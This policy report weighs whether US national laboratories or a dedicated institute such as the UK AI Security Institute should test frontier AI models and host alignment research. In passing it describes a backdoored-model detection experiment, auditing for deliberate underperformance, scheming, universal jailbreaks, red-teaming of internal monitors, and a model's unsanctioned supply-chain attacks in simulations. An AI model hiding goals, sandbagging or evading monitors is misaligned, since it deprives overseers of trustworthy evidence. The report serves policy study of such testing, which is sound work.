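# Should national laboratories host frontier AI evaluation and alignment research?

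## What the national laboratories are and what they would be asked to do

The national laboratories of the United States are 17 research institutions under the Department of Energy (DOE). Several date from the wartime project to build the atomic bomb. Today they design nuclear weapons, run reactors and particle accelerators, and operate some of the fastest computers in the world. Some lawmakers and officials also want them to test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and study how to make such models behave as intended. Others agree that this work should be done but would prefer that a different body do it.

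Frontier models are among the most capable AI models of their time. Some bills in Congress set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations in training. Their developers are the companies that train them, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, or act harmfully on its own. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend, and to detect when they do not.

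The choice of host became pressing in 2026, when the White House set up a scheme for testing models before release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that officials had completed a voluntary framework for measuring whether frontier models can carry out cyberattacks, weeks after rogue AI agents broke into real companies. The White House did not disclose the document, the metrics or the starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, has the central role. Its director helps set a classified threshold and then decides which models cross it, according to *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). The government asks the developers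 of those models for up to 30 days of access before the first outside partners receive them.

Other parts of the government also test models. CAISSI, the AI testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a partnership with the company Scale AI. The partnership produced DualChem, a set of test tasks meant to help agencies judge the risk of models in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). NIST also announced a general evaluation platform in July (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). The Department of Energy has its own programme. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists adversarial tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and for cyberattacks on the power grid. In these tests, testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model.

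### The 17 laboratories

Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia are the three laboratories that exist mainly for nuclear weapons. They answer to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that runs the weapons programme. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear explosives. Sandia engineers the rest of the weapon and makes sure the parts work together.

Ten more belong to DOE's Office of Science. Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Argonne near Chicago work in many fields and have thousands of outside users. Others are narrower. Fermilab studies particle physics, and Ames, with about 300 staff, studies materials. The remaining four laboratories work mainly on nuclear energy, renewable energy, fossil energy and the clean-up of nuclear sites. So a proposal to use "the national laboratories" for AI testing would in practice involve perhaps half of them.

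The national laboratories had about 75,000 staff and $24 billion in operating costs in fiscal year 2023, based on adding up their own fact sheets, the first of which is Ames National Laboratory's *At a Glance* (2025). The three weapons laboratories account for nearly half of both totals. The table shows that year's figures for the eight laboratories most obviously relevant to AI work.

| Laboratory | Main work | Operating contractor | Staff | Operating costs |
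|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | Weapon design, plutonium | Triad National Security | 11,591 | $4.0bn |
| Lawrence Livermore | Weapon design, fusion, computing | Lawrence Livermore National Security | 9,291 | $3.2bn |
| Sandia | Non-nuclear weapon parts, engineering | National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia | 14,368 | $4.6bn |
| Oak Ridge | Materials, neutrons, isotopes, computing | UT-Battelle | 6,467 | $2.6bn |
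| Argonne | X-ray science, energy, computing | UChicago Argonne | 3,994 | $1.3bn |
| Pacific Northwest | Chemistry, power grid, cybersecurity | Battelle Memorial Institute | 5,522 | $1.5bn |
| Idaho | Reactors, security of industrial systems | Battelle Energy Alliance | 6,475 | $1.8bn |
| Lawrence Berkeley | Materials, biology, computing | University of California | 3,804 | $1.2bn |

The weapons laboratories have grown since then. Sandia National Laboratories had 16,320 employees and $5.77 billion in funding in fiscal 2025, almost two thirds of it for nuclear deterrence. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Lab at a Glance* (2025) reports funding of $3.71 billion and a staff of 9,340.

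After weapons, the laboratories are best known for their computers. *Accelerating AI Sustainability and Innovation at the Department of Energy* (Das, 2024) counted ten DOE machines that had ranked as the world's most powerful since 1987. Livermore's El Capitan later took first place at 2.79 exaflops, or 2.79 billion billion operations a second. DOE launched its main AI programme, the Genesis Mission, in November 2025. It uses these machines and the laboratories' data to speed up science, which is a different purpose from checking whether a company's model is dangerous.

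### Who owns them and who runs them

The government owns the sites and pays outside organisations, called operating contractors, to run all but one of them. A contractor may be a university (Stanford runs SLAC, an accelerator laboratory in California), a non-profit such as Battelle, or a company or consortium set up for the purpose. The exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, a fossil-energy laboratory of about 700 people, which the government runs itself.

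The arrangement goes back to the Manhattan Project. According to the Department of Energy (2024), the government needed a flexible agreement under which outsiders could manage scientific and production facilities it owned, and DOE still uses a descendant of that agreement at almost all of the laboratories. The contractor employs the scientists, so federal pay scales and hiring rules mostly do not apply. DOE can also change the contractor without breaking up the laboratory. It did so at Los Alamos in 2018 after health and safety failures, although the University of California belonged to both the outgoing and the incoming teams. Contractors' fees average less than 3.5 per cent of annual operating costs, and less than 1 per cent at the Office of Science laboratories, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy*.

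Legally, the 16 contractor-run laboratories are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo 2026), a briefing for Congress, lists 41 such centers under 12 agencies. An FFRDC exists to meet a long-term research need that neither the government's own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. It works closely with a sponsoring agency under renewable contracts of up to five years. The agency may give it access to data, including companies' proprietary data, that an ordinary contractor would not normally see. In return, the center must act objectively, avoid organizational conflicts of interest (ties or other work that could bias its judgment or give it an unfair advantage), and not use its special access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts.

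Two of these rules bear on AI. FFRDCs were built to handle sensitive company property, and an unreleased frontier model is among the most sensitive property a company has. But the rules also weigh against giving an FFRDC work that private firms can do equally well, and private firms already evaluate models. The case for using a laboratory is therefore strongest where it has something private firms lack, such as people who know how a nuclear weapon works.

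Nearly all the laboratories' research money is federal. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers* shows that businesses funded $257 million, or 0.8 per cent, of the $31.8 billion that FFRDCs spent on research in fiscal 2025. The laboratories also work for agencies other than DOE. Sandia earned $1.6 billion from this work in 2025, most of it from the Department of Defense. A laboratory can also sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) to do research with a company. So CAISI, the NSA or a developer could bring AI work to a laboratory without anyone first making DOE responsible for AI safety. However, DOE reviews an Office of Science laboratory in depth if its outside work grows too large relative to its main budget.

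### Five jobs under one word

"Hosting" AI evaluation and alignment research can mean any of five jobs.

- Lending computers and secure rooms. Someone else brings the model and the testers. The laboratory provides processors, a network with no connection to the internet and a building where people may discuss secrets.
- Supplying weapons experts. Laboratory scientists write questions or grade answers for a test that another body designs and runs.
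- Running evaluations. The laboratory picks the methods, does the tests and writes up the results.
- Doing alignment research. Laboratory staff look for better ways to train models and to catch them misbehaving, whether or not a particular model is about to go on sale.
- Deciding whether a model may be released. This is a regulator's power.

A laboratory could do one of these jobs without doing the others. It could lend a secure room to CAISI for a decade and never express an opinion about a model. It could also be excellent at grading answers about plutonium without being the right body to decide what a company may sell. Under the voluntary framework of 2026, the developer makes that decision. Even the Federation of American Scientists, which wants defence FFRDCs to check the NSA's assessments from outside, would leave final authorization to federal agencies. Few people in this debate propose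 that an operating contractor should hold a veto, and much of the disagreement about "the laboratories" concerns the jobs between lending a room and deciding whether a model can be released.

### What an evaluation involves

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model would help a chemistry graduate make a nerve agent. An inexpensive first step is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Chemists write the questions, and software does most of the marking. A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that it would help a person more than a search engine would.

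That difference is called uplift, the help a model gives a person beyond what other available means provide. Measuring it requires a trial with people. Evaluators might recruit 80 volunteers with similar training and randomly assign them to two groups of 40. Both groups may use the internet, and one may also use the model. Everyone plans the synthesis of a harmless substance that requires similar skills, and chemists grade the plans without knowing who had the model. If 12 people succeed with the model and 6 without it, the success rates are 30 and 15 per cent, and the estimated uplift is 15 percentage points.

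These numbers are invented to illustrate a real difficulty. With groups of 40, the 95 per cent confidence interval around that estimate runs from roughly −3 to +33 points. The result is consistent with a model that doubles or triples the number of successful amateurs, but also with one that has no effect. A more precise estimate would require more volunteers and more expert time, while the developer may be waiting to release the model.

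Such a trial needs access to the model before release, preferably to a version without its usual safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer a question may still be able to answer it. It needs chemists more than AI researchers. It takes little computing by industry standards, since the evaluators run a finished model rather than train one. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* estimates that computing would cost millions of dollars a year at an institution that does this work regularly, compared with tens or hundreds of millions to build one industry-scale model from scratch.

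How much of an evaluation must be secret depends on the subject. In chemistry, evaluators can often use a harmless substitute. In nuclear weapons, the correct answers may be Restricted Data, the weapons information that the Atomic Energy Act classifies no matter who produces it. Only people with clearances can then write the questions or mark the answers, which is why NNSA, and not Anthropic alone, tested Anthropic's Claude models on nuclear matters. Cyber evaluations usually need no volunteers, because the model itself attacks a mock computer network and the evaluators record how far it gets. The model must not be able to leave that network.

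### What an alignment experiment involves

A typical alignment experiment looks more like ordinary computer science. Suppose researchers want to know whether a second team could detect a model with a hidden aim. One team trains a medium-sized model to insert a security flaw into computer code whenever a certain phrase appears in the request. It gives the second team this model and an untouched copy without saying which is which. The second team questions both models, searches their training data and examines the patterns of activity inside them. The researchers record whether the second team found the hidden behavior, which method revealed it, and how often the team wrongly flagged the untouched copy. If a method works, the researchers hide the behavior better and repeat the test.

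This takes deeper access than an uplift trial. A chemist can judge a model's answers through a chat window, but the inspectors here need the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and must be able to retrain it. The work also requires machine learning specialists and a steady supply of processors for repeated training runs, though researchers can learn a lot from models much smaller than frontier models. It requires almost no classified knowledge. An experiment on a developer's best model would involve a commercial secret, but the developer already has the means to protect it.

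Evaluations and alignment research tend to suit different hosts. The laboratories' weapons experts and security clearances are the hardest things for other institutions to copy, but they matter only for some evaluations and for very little alignment research. To host alignment research, the laboratories would have to compete on computers and staff, where developers and universities are also strong.

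### The other candidates

Four alternatives to the national laboratories come up most often. One is a dedicated AI safety institute, a civilian government body that mainly tests models, like CAISI or the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Another is a security agency, most obviously the NSA, which already has the lead role in the 2026 cyber framework. A third, which the Federation of American Scientists has proposed, is a new AI research centre set up as an FFRDC at the Department of Commerce. The last is a market of private verifiers, companies that the government would license to test models against public standards.

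Combinations are possible, and an institute that borrows weapons experts from Los Alamos would already be one.

The debate is mainly American because few other governments have such laboratories. DOE calls its system the most comprehensive of its kind in the world. That claim is self-interested, but few other countries seem to have weapons designers, cleared staff, top-ranked supercomputers and large civilian science programmes in one network. France's atomic energy commission is perhaps the closest match among US allies. Britain has a nuclear weapons establishment at Aldermaston but no network on the American scale, and its government created UK AISI to test frontier models.

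## The case for giving the work to the national laboratories

Supporters of the laboratories first point to how little evidence the government has about frontier AI. Developers know far more about their models than anyone in government does, and they choose what to publish. If Congress wrote rules for AI today, it would have to rely heavily on what the companies say. Supporters want a public body that can examine the models itself, and they see DOE as the natural choice because it has handled dangerous technology in secret for decades.

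Supporters disagree about how much of the work to give the national laboratories. Some want DOE to test every frontier model for every serious danger. Others would give the laboratories only the tests that require secret information and leave the rest to NIST.

### A compulsory programme at DOE

The most ambitious proposal is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. The bill would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program, whose results would help Congress decide how to regulate AI.

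The bill covers any system that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Livermore's El Capitan, running non-stop at its theoretical peak speed, would need about 415 days to perform that many, although AI training uses less precise arithmetic that runs faster. The Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a resolution approving it. This stops the department from expanding its own authority, but it also means that if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing, the programme could not cover them until Congress acted.

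Anyone who builds, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use would have to take part, and so would a company that had only begun a training run. On request, the developer would have to give the Secretary the system's code, training data, weights and design details. Nobody could release a system, including by publishing its weights for anyone to download, without meeting these duties. The bill sets a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation, with no maximum.

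The ban applies only to developers that don't take part in testing or don't hand over what the Secretary asks for, and a model doesn't have to pass the tests. If DOE's testers found that a new model could plan an attack on the power grid, they would report the danger to the developer, recommend ways to contain it and include the finding in their advice to Congress. A developer that had cooperated could still release the model. But the bill sets no deadline for finishing a test, so if taking part means waiting for the result, a slow department could hold up a model for months.

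The tests would estimate how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary or terrorist group, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming, in which a system deceives the people who design or operate it, for example by hiding what it can do. It also covers significant damage to civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets, though weapons designers have no special insight into labour markets.

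Some of the bill's definitions are very broad. A system that behaves contrary to its operator's instructions meets the test for loss of control. Read literally, that includes a chatbot that writes 300 words when the user asked for 200. DOE would have to decide which departures from instructions matter, which is a hard research question, and the bill gives little guidance on it.

Part of the testing would be classified. Red teams, groups that play the attacker, would try to get past a model's safeguards with the skill of a sophisticated criminal or spy. The programme would also arrange blind evaluations and independent third-party assessments, but only "to the extent feasible". DOE would judge what was feasible, even though the third-party assessments are the bill's main check on the quality of its work.

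Within 360 days the Secretary would send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight, and update it every year. The plan could recommend licences, monitoring of computer hardware or a new agency. DOE would also have to assess whether AI could reach superintelligence, meaning that it matched or exceeded people at most mental tasks, worked on its own for long periods and could change itself in ways that escaped human control. If that seemed likely, the department would prepare options that might include nationalisation. In its paper *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI, welcomed this part as a sign that the sponsors took the subject seriously. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

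The bill names DOE but never the laboratories. DOE would presumably turn to them, since they employ most of its scientists, but the Secretary could also hire private testers. The sponsors have argued publicly that they want "a federal entity" to be "on the lookout" for threats, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports. This is a good argument for having a government tester, but it gives little reason to choose DOE. The bill treats that choice as provisional, because the department's first plan could propose moving the work elsewhere.

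Developers seldom give outsiders access to model weights. S. 2938 would solve this problem for alignment researchers by making access a legal duty. But Congress could attach the same duty to any agency, so compulsory access is a reason to pass a law but doesn't favor any particular host. The case for DOE has to rest on things Congress cannot transfer by statute, such as experienced staff, closed buildings and knowledge of weapons.

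The bill also authorises no money. It was introduced while President Trump was moving away from his predecessor's safety-centred approach to AI, as FedScoop noted at the time. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed no action after the bill's referral to the Senate's commerce committee on the day of introduction. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 if this Congress does not pass it.

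### An earlier plan that included alignment research

S. 2938 is mostly about testing. A bill in the previous Congress, the *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), would have had the laboratories do alignment research as well. In September 2023 David Turk, then deputy secretary of energy, and Rick Stevens, a computer scientist at Argonne, testified on DOE's role in AI before the Senate's energy committee. The committee's chairman, Joe Manchin, and the Republican Lisa Murkowski introduced the bill the following July.

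The bill's opening findings probably state the supporters' case more fully than any other bill does. The laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, many with long experience of the mathematics and computing behind machine learning. DOE has built and run the country's leading supercomputers for decades. Its 34 user facilities, which outside scientists can book for experiments, produce huge amounts of open data, and NNSA holds unmatched data on nuclear weapons. Supporters argue that these assets are worth most together. A university might match the laboratories' researchers, and a cloud company might match their processors, but neither has the classified data.

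The bill defined alignment as research that "aims to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions". It required the Secretary to set up work on alignment, reliability and security across the department, with classified and unclassified data platforms. At least eight laboratories would win new AI centres through a competition, and the department would hire and train at least 500 researchers.

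Under the bill, a separate programme would have assessed the risks of AI and tried to reduce them. It would first have produced a taxonomy of dangers relevant to DOE's work. The taxonomy had to include AI that helps with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, writes malicious software, deceives a human operator, or acts on its own in ways that conflict with what people intend. DOE would have consulted the Secretary of Commerce, the director of the NSA and several other security officials. But developers would have had no duty to supply their models, so DOE could have studied only its own systems and whatever companies chose to share.

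As introduced, the bill authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years. Each centre would get at least $30 million a year, so eight would get at least $240 million, a tenth of the total. The bill did not guarantee alignment a share. The rest of it mostly covered collecting scientific data, buying computers and building "best-in-class" models, and even the centres' stated aims were faster deployment and American competitiveness.

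People who train large models learn how they go wrong, which is why the leading developers keep their alignment teams close to their training teams. A laboratory that built its own models might therefore do better alignment research than one that only inspected other people's. But an organisation responsible for both building models and safety work may spend most of its money on building, especially when Congress has not promised a specific amount for safety. The Genesis Mission also emphasises scientific results.

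The energy committee sent an amended version of the bill to the full Senate in November 2024. The amendments added a few dangers to the taxonomy, including hackers stealing or tampering with a system's data. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### Giving the laboratories only the secret work

The U.S. Departments of Energy and Commerce have already agreed to a more limited version of this arrangement. In August 2024, the Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* with NIST divided the testing of AI models between them. NIST is part of the Department of Commerce and then housed the AI Safety Institute, which has since become CAISI. The table shows the division of responsibilities.

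| Danger | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | DOE leads | DOE leads |
| Chemical and biological | NIST leads, DOE also tests | DOE tests |
| Cyberattack | NIST leads | No assignment |
| Autonomy and loss of control | NIST leads | No assignment |

The two departments divided the work by secrecy and expertise. DOE (here including NNSA) took nuclear questions, whether or not the answers were secret, and would test models in chemistry and biology before and after release. NIST took the wider questions of public safety, the economy and society, where most of the work can be done in the open. If a classified test produced an important result, DOE would brief NIST staff with the right clearance and a need to know.

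NIST would lead negotiations with developers over access to models on behalf of both departments, and would put DOE in touch with foreign governments and private testers. Developers would then have a single agency to bargain with, and scientists at laboratories such as Los Alamos would not have to draft contracts. However, DOE's testers would depend on the access NIST secured, and developers could refuse to give it.

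DOE would tell NIST which of its computers and secure cloud systems suited AI testing, and would make its "best effort" to meet requests for time on them. Laboratory staff would take part as DOE or NNSA directed, within the terms of the laboratories' operating contracts. NIST would approach the laboratories through DOE's programme offices. An institute official who wanted three Livermore biologists for two weeks would therefore need the cooperation of a second department, and possibly of the laboratory's contractor.

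The departments did not name alignment research in their agreement. They agreed to work together on research into AI models and on tools that reduce risk, which could include alignment research, but most of their specific promises concern tests and privacy technology. People can therefore support this limited agreement without having a view on where alignment research should go.

In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute built on the agreement by setting up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force. DOE and ten of its laboratories took part, along with defence, homeland security and health agencies. The civilian institute again had the central role, as chair, and the laboratories supplied specialists.

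Some senators want to write a similar partnership into law. The TEST AI Act, a bipartisan bill, would create a pilot testbed (a shared facility for trying out tests) run jointly by DOE and NIST. The testbed would develop and refine the measurements used to judge AI systems, and the laboratories would have a large part in it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill calls for Energy, NIST team-up on AI evaluations*. Improving these measurements is a more basic task than judging a particular model, because if two teams test the same model for chemical uplift and reach opposite conclusions, someone has to find out which method was at fault.

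The 2024 memorandum is probably still in effect on paper. It runs until August 2029, five years after the last signature, though either department can leave with 30 days' notice. President Trump revoked the executive order behind much of it in January 2025, but the departments had signed under older laws that remain in force. It is less clear how far officials still follow it. It creates no legal obligations and provides no money, and the institute it relied on has changed its name twice. It is also out of date on cyber testing, because it assigned classified cyber tests to nobody and the White House gave the NSA the central role in them in 2026.

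The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 also affects the arrangement. Starting that year, NNSA may spend its AI money only on its own nuclear security missions, under the section of the U.S. Code headed *Appropriate scoping of artificial intelligence research within the administration*. The rest of DOE may still run national security AI programmes, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*. Outside bodies may use NNSA's resources for a lasting programme of this kind if they pay the full cost and do not interfere with nuclear work.

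The restriction reserves the AI budgets of the three largest laboratories for nuclear work. Testing whether a model can help design a bomb presumably counts as nuclear security, but testing whether it resists being shut down probably does not. If CAISI wanted Livermore to run $4 million worth of loss-of-control tests, it would probably have to find the money, whereas the 2024 memorandum had each department pay its own costs. The restriction is a bigger problem for anyone who wants DOE to test for everything.

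### Two members of Congress, two hosts

The most recent bill in the laboratories' favour adopts only the nuclear part of S. 2938. Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026) on 27 July. The ATOMIC Act directs NNSA, through the Secretary of Energy, to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation Program.

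The ATOMIC Act would have the national laboratories test whether AI models reveal sensitive nuclear information, get around their safeguards, deceive people or act unpredictably when the stakes are high, according to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. The laboratories would also help write technical standards and plans for containing a threat. DOE would report to Congress within a year and then annually, for seven years. Maloy chose the laboratories because the country "already has the world's leading nuclear security experts in our National Laboratories".

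The bill lists what would count as an AI nuclear incident. KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) gives the main items:

- A model produces information likely to help someone build or obtain a nuclear weapon illegally.
- A model produces Restricted Data.
- People lose control of nuclear weapons, material or facilities.
- A terrorist group or foreign adversary gains access to such a system or interferes with it.
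- A model schemes in relation to weapons, materials, facilities or stockpiles.

The laboratories have the strongest claim to evaluations that involve Restricted Data. If a model produced a page about plutonium, most AI researchers could not tell whether it was accurate and secret, accurate but already public, or wrong. The laboratories' claim is weaker for tests of scheming. Building a realistic test set in a nuclear facility requires knowing how the facility works, but judging whether the model is deceiving its operators still requires AI researchers.

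Only large developers would have to take part. Jacobs's office says this means those that invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years, while KSL reports that heavy use of computing could also qualify a developer. Developers would provide secure access and technical information, and the bill would protect their trade secrets. KSL says the tests would take place before public release, but Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, told its reporter that the bill was about research and was "not putting guardrails on it". Like S. 2938, the bill therefore seems designed mainly to inform Congress.

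In November the same two representatives, joined by the Virginia Democrat Don Beyer, turned to frontier AI as a whole and this time chose Commerce. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), also from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, announced a plan for compulsory safety frameworks, reports of dangerous incidents and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model. It does not mention DOE. A discussion draft of the resulting SAFE AI Act followed in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any use, even internal. The Commerce Secretary could block a release, and CAISSI could limit how fast a developer's models gained new abilities. Two rival bills also place the regulator in Commerce.

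This is a problem for the view that DOE should do everything. Jacobs and Maloy plainly trust the laboratories with nuclear questions, but they chose a different host to cover the full range of dangers and hold power over releases. Their two bills would fit together quite well, with CAISSI's evaluators doing most of the testing and NNSA doing the nuclear part. That arrangement is close to the one in the 2024 memorandum, but it would have the force of law.

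*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short, unsigned policy paper, would give the laboratories another role, setting a common scale of AI hazards with NIST and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would publish it within six months. For each level, they would specify the safeguards a developer must have. Like the SAFE AI Act draft, the paper would also station federal examiners inside companies, though nothing in the paper connects it to that bill.

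The paper takes DOE's classification of nuclear hazards as one of its models. DOE sorts its nuclear facilities by whether an accident could cause harm beyond the site boundary, across the site, or only nearby. The quantity of radioactive material in the building largely determines the category. AI has no equivalent quantity. The closest is training computation, which is a poor guide because two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in how much information about viruses they can provide. The laboratories could apply their long experience of matching safeguards to hazards, but someone would first have to work out how to measure the hazard from an AI model.

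### The facts the case needs

Much of the disagreement over the laboratories is about facts, and some of those facts matter only to people who want DOE to do all of the work.

- **Secrets matter for enough of the tests.** If only nuclear tests require classified knowledge, the ATOMIC Act is about the right size and S. 2938 is much too big. The broader case needs secrecy to be important in biology, cyberattacks or loss of control as well.
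- **The laboratories have the right AI staff, or can hire them.** A physicist who can recognise a correct weapon design may have no idea whether a model is hiding its abilities, and developers also want the people who could find out.
- **The computers and secure rooms are suitable and free.** A famous supercomputer is of little use to an evaluator if it runs the model badly or if weapons scientists have booked it until spring.
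- **DOE would keep paying for the work.** S. 2938 provides no funds, and the department has other priorities. A week before the ATOMIC Act appeared, the White House announced plans to invest $5 billion in the Genesis Mission, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026).
- **Laboratories can deliver bad news about a developer.** This includes a developer that supplies their own AI tools or works with them on research. It matters less if the laboratory only grades answers and another body writes the report.
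- **Results would arrive in time to be useful.** The 2026 voluntary framework asks for at most 30 days of early access. If arranging clearances, contracts and a closed network takes 60, the laboratory's findings can still teach Congress something about AI, but the model will already be on sale.

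## The case for a dedicated AI safety institute

Supporters of a dedicated institute expect delays wherever AI testing is one task among dozens. At Livermore, for example, an AI evaluation would compete with nuclear stockpile work for staff, secure rooms and processors. A dedicated institute would exist only to understand frontier models, so evaluations would be its main work.

Supporters also think a single mission has practical advantages. Machine learning researchers may prefer to work at an institute devoted to their subject. Developers may be more willing to share an unreleased model with a civilian body that doesn't build weapons, gather intelligence or train competing models. Most of the work doesn't require secret information, so the institute can publish its methods and let outsiders check them for mistakes. It can also work closely with foreign governments, which is harder for people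 who handle weapon designs.

Britain has been trying this out since 2023.

### What Britain built

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) as the AI Safety Institute. Parliament has never passed a law to establish it. The institute describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so its staff are civil servants and ministers are in charge.

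UK AISI had a budget of £66 million in 2025/26. DSIT (2025) then planned to give it £60 million a year until 2029/30 to maintain its current operations. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million. If the institute spends the extra money over the same four years, its budget will average £90 million a year. Sandia alone receives nearly 50 times as much, though mostly for nuclear deterrence.

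The AI Security Institute has hired quickly for a government office. According to its blog, by February 2024 it had recruited leaders from Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, along with 23 researchers. Three months later it had more than 30 technical staff and was opening an office in San Francisco, close to several developers. It now has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT's annual report (2026). This is fairly good evidence that a government can attract AI researchers if it gives them an institution of their own.

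UK AISI can run large experiments on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025. When the institute was founded, the government promised it priority on the national AI computers. Evaluations need less computing than training does, but the amount still affects the results. The institute found in 2026 that AI agents solve harder tasks when evaluators let them use more computing during a test, and that the frontier then appears to advance at a different rate. An evaluator with limited computing may therefore report that a model is safer than it is.

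UK AISI also funds alignment research by others. In February 2026 its Alignment Project announced its first 60 grants, and new partners brought the total funding to £27 million. That comes to about £450,000 per project if these projects receive all of it. The institute also does some alignment research itself. In December 2025 it published the results of an auditing game, in which one team of researchers tried to find what another had hidden. The game compared ten methods of catching models that deliberately underperform.

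### Access by agreement

DSIT says the institute has access agreements with the major developers. Some of this access comes before release. In 2024, UK AISI and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before deployment. In 2025, UK AISI examined an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.5 for signs of misalignment. By July 2026, it was also attacking developers' internal monitoring systems to see what they would miss, which a developer would be unlikely to allow without trusting the people doing it.

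But the developer can also withdraw access to its models. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark answered that existing regulators were best placed to handle most AI systems, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Sixteen months later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed the lack of legal powers over model access among ten gaps in British policy.

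Access may also depend on the US government. In October 2026 ministers confirmed that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says this followed "work with leading AI developers and the US Government", which suggests that the developers' consent alone was no longer enough.

An evaluator that relies on goodwill may hesitate to publish something embarrassing. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, raised a related problem with the prime minister in November. According to the transcript he published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks through the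 software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. Although UK AISI has published unflattering results like this about named models, outsiders cannot tell what the institute has agreed to leave out.

### Borrowing the people with clearances

UK AISI gets some of its security expertise from other parts of the British state. In February 2025 it partnered with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation. AI Now, a research group critical of the AI industry, saw the partnership as a turn towards military uses of AI and warned that security flaws in AI models made such uses dangerous. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in March 2026 that the institute works with "the national security community and government experts". The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the public arm of British signals intelligence, helps the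 institute with cyber work.

UK AISI is the British version of a civilian institute that borrows specialists from Los Alamos. The arrangement seems to work well for cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, which the institute's publications regularly cover. But no title on its blog since early 2024 mentions nuclear weapons. Britain may test AI models for nuclear risks in secret, or it may do little of this testing. Either way, UK AISI provides no public evidence that a civilian institute can handle nuclear weapons, the subject on which the American laboratories have their strongest claim.

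The government is building a separate £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give it up to £200 million in credits to use their models. This support could create a conflict of interest if the lab ever had to evaluate those models.

### Publishing and working with allies

UK AISI published about 40 blog posts between February and October 2026, many of them introducing new papers or tools. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests, including searches for universal jailbreaks, which are general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute's testers needed minutes to find one in an earlier generation of models and several hours in a later one, roughly a 40-fold improvement. They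 still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* makes no policy recommendations, which probably helps the institute stay on good terms with both ministers and developers.

The institute also publishes Inspect, its open-source tool for running evaluations, which lets other testers repeat its work. DSIT calls Inspect an international reference point. A weapons laboratory could publish such a tool too, but it would have less reason to prioritize doing so.

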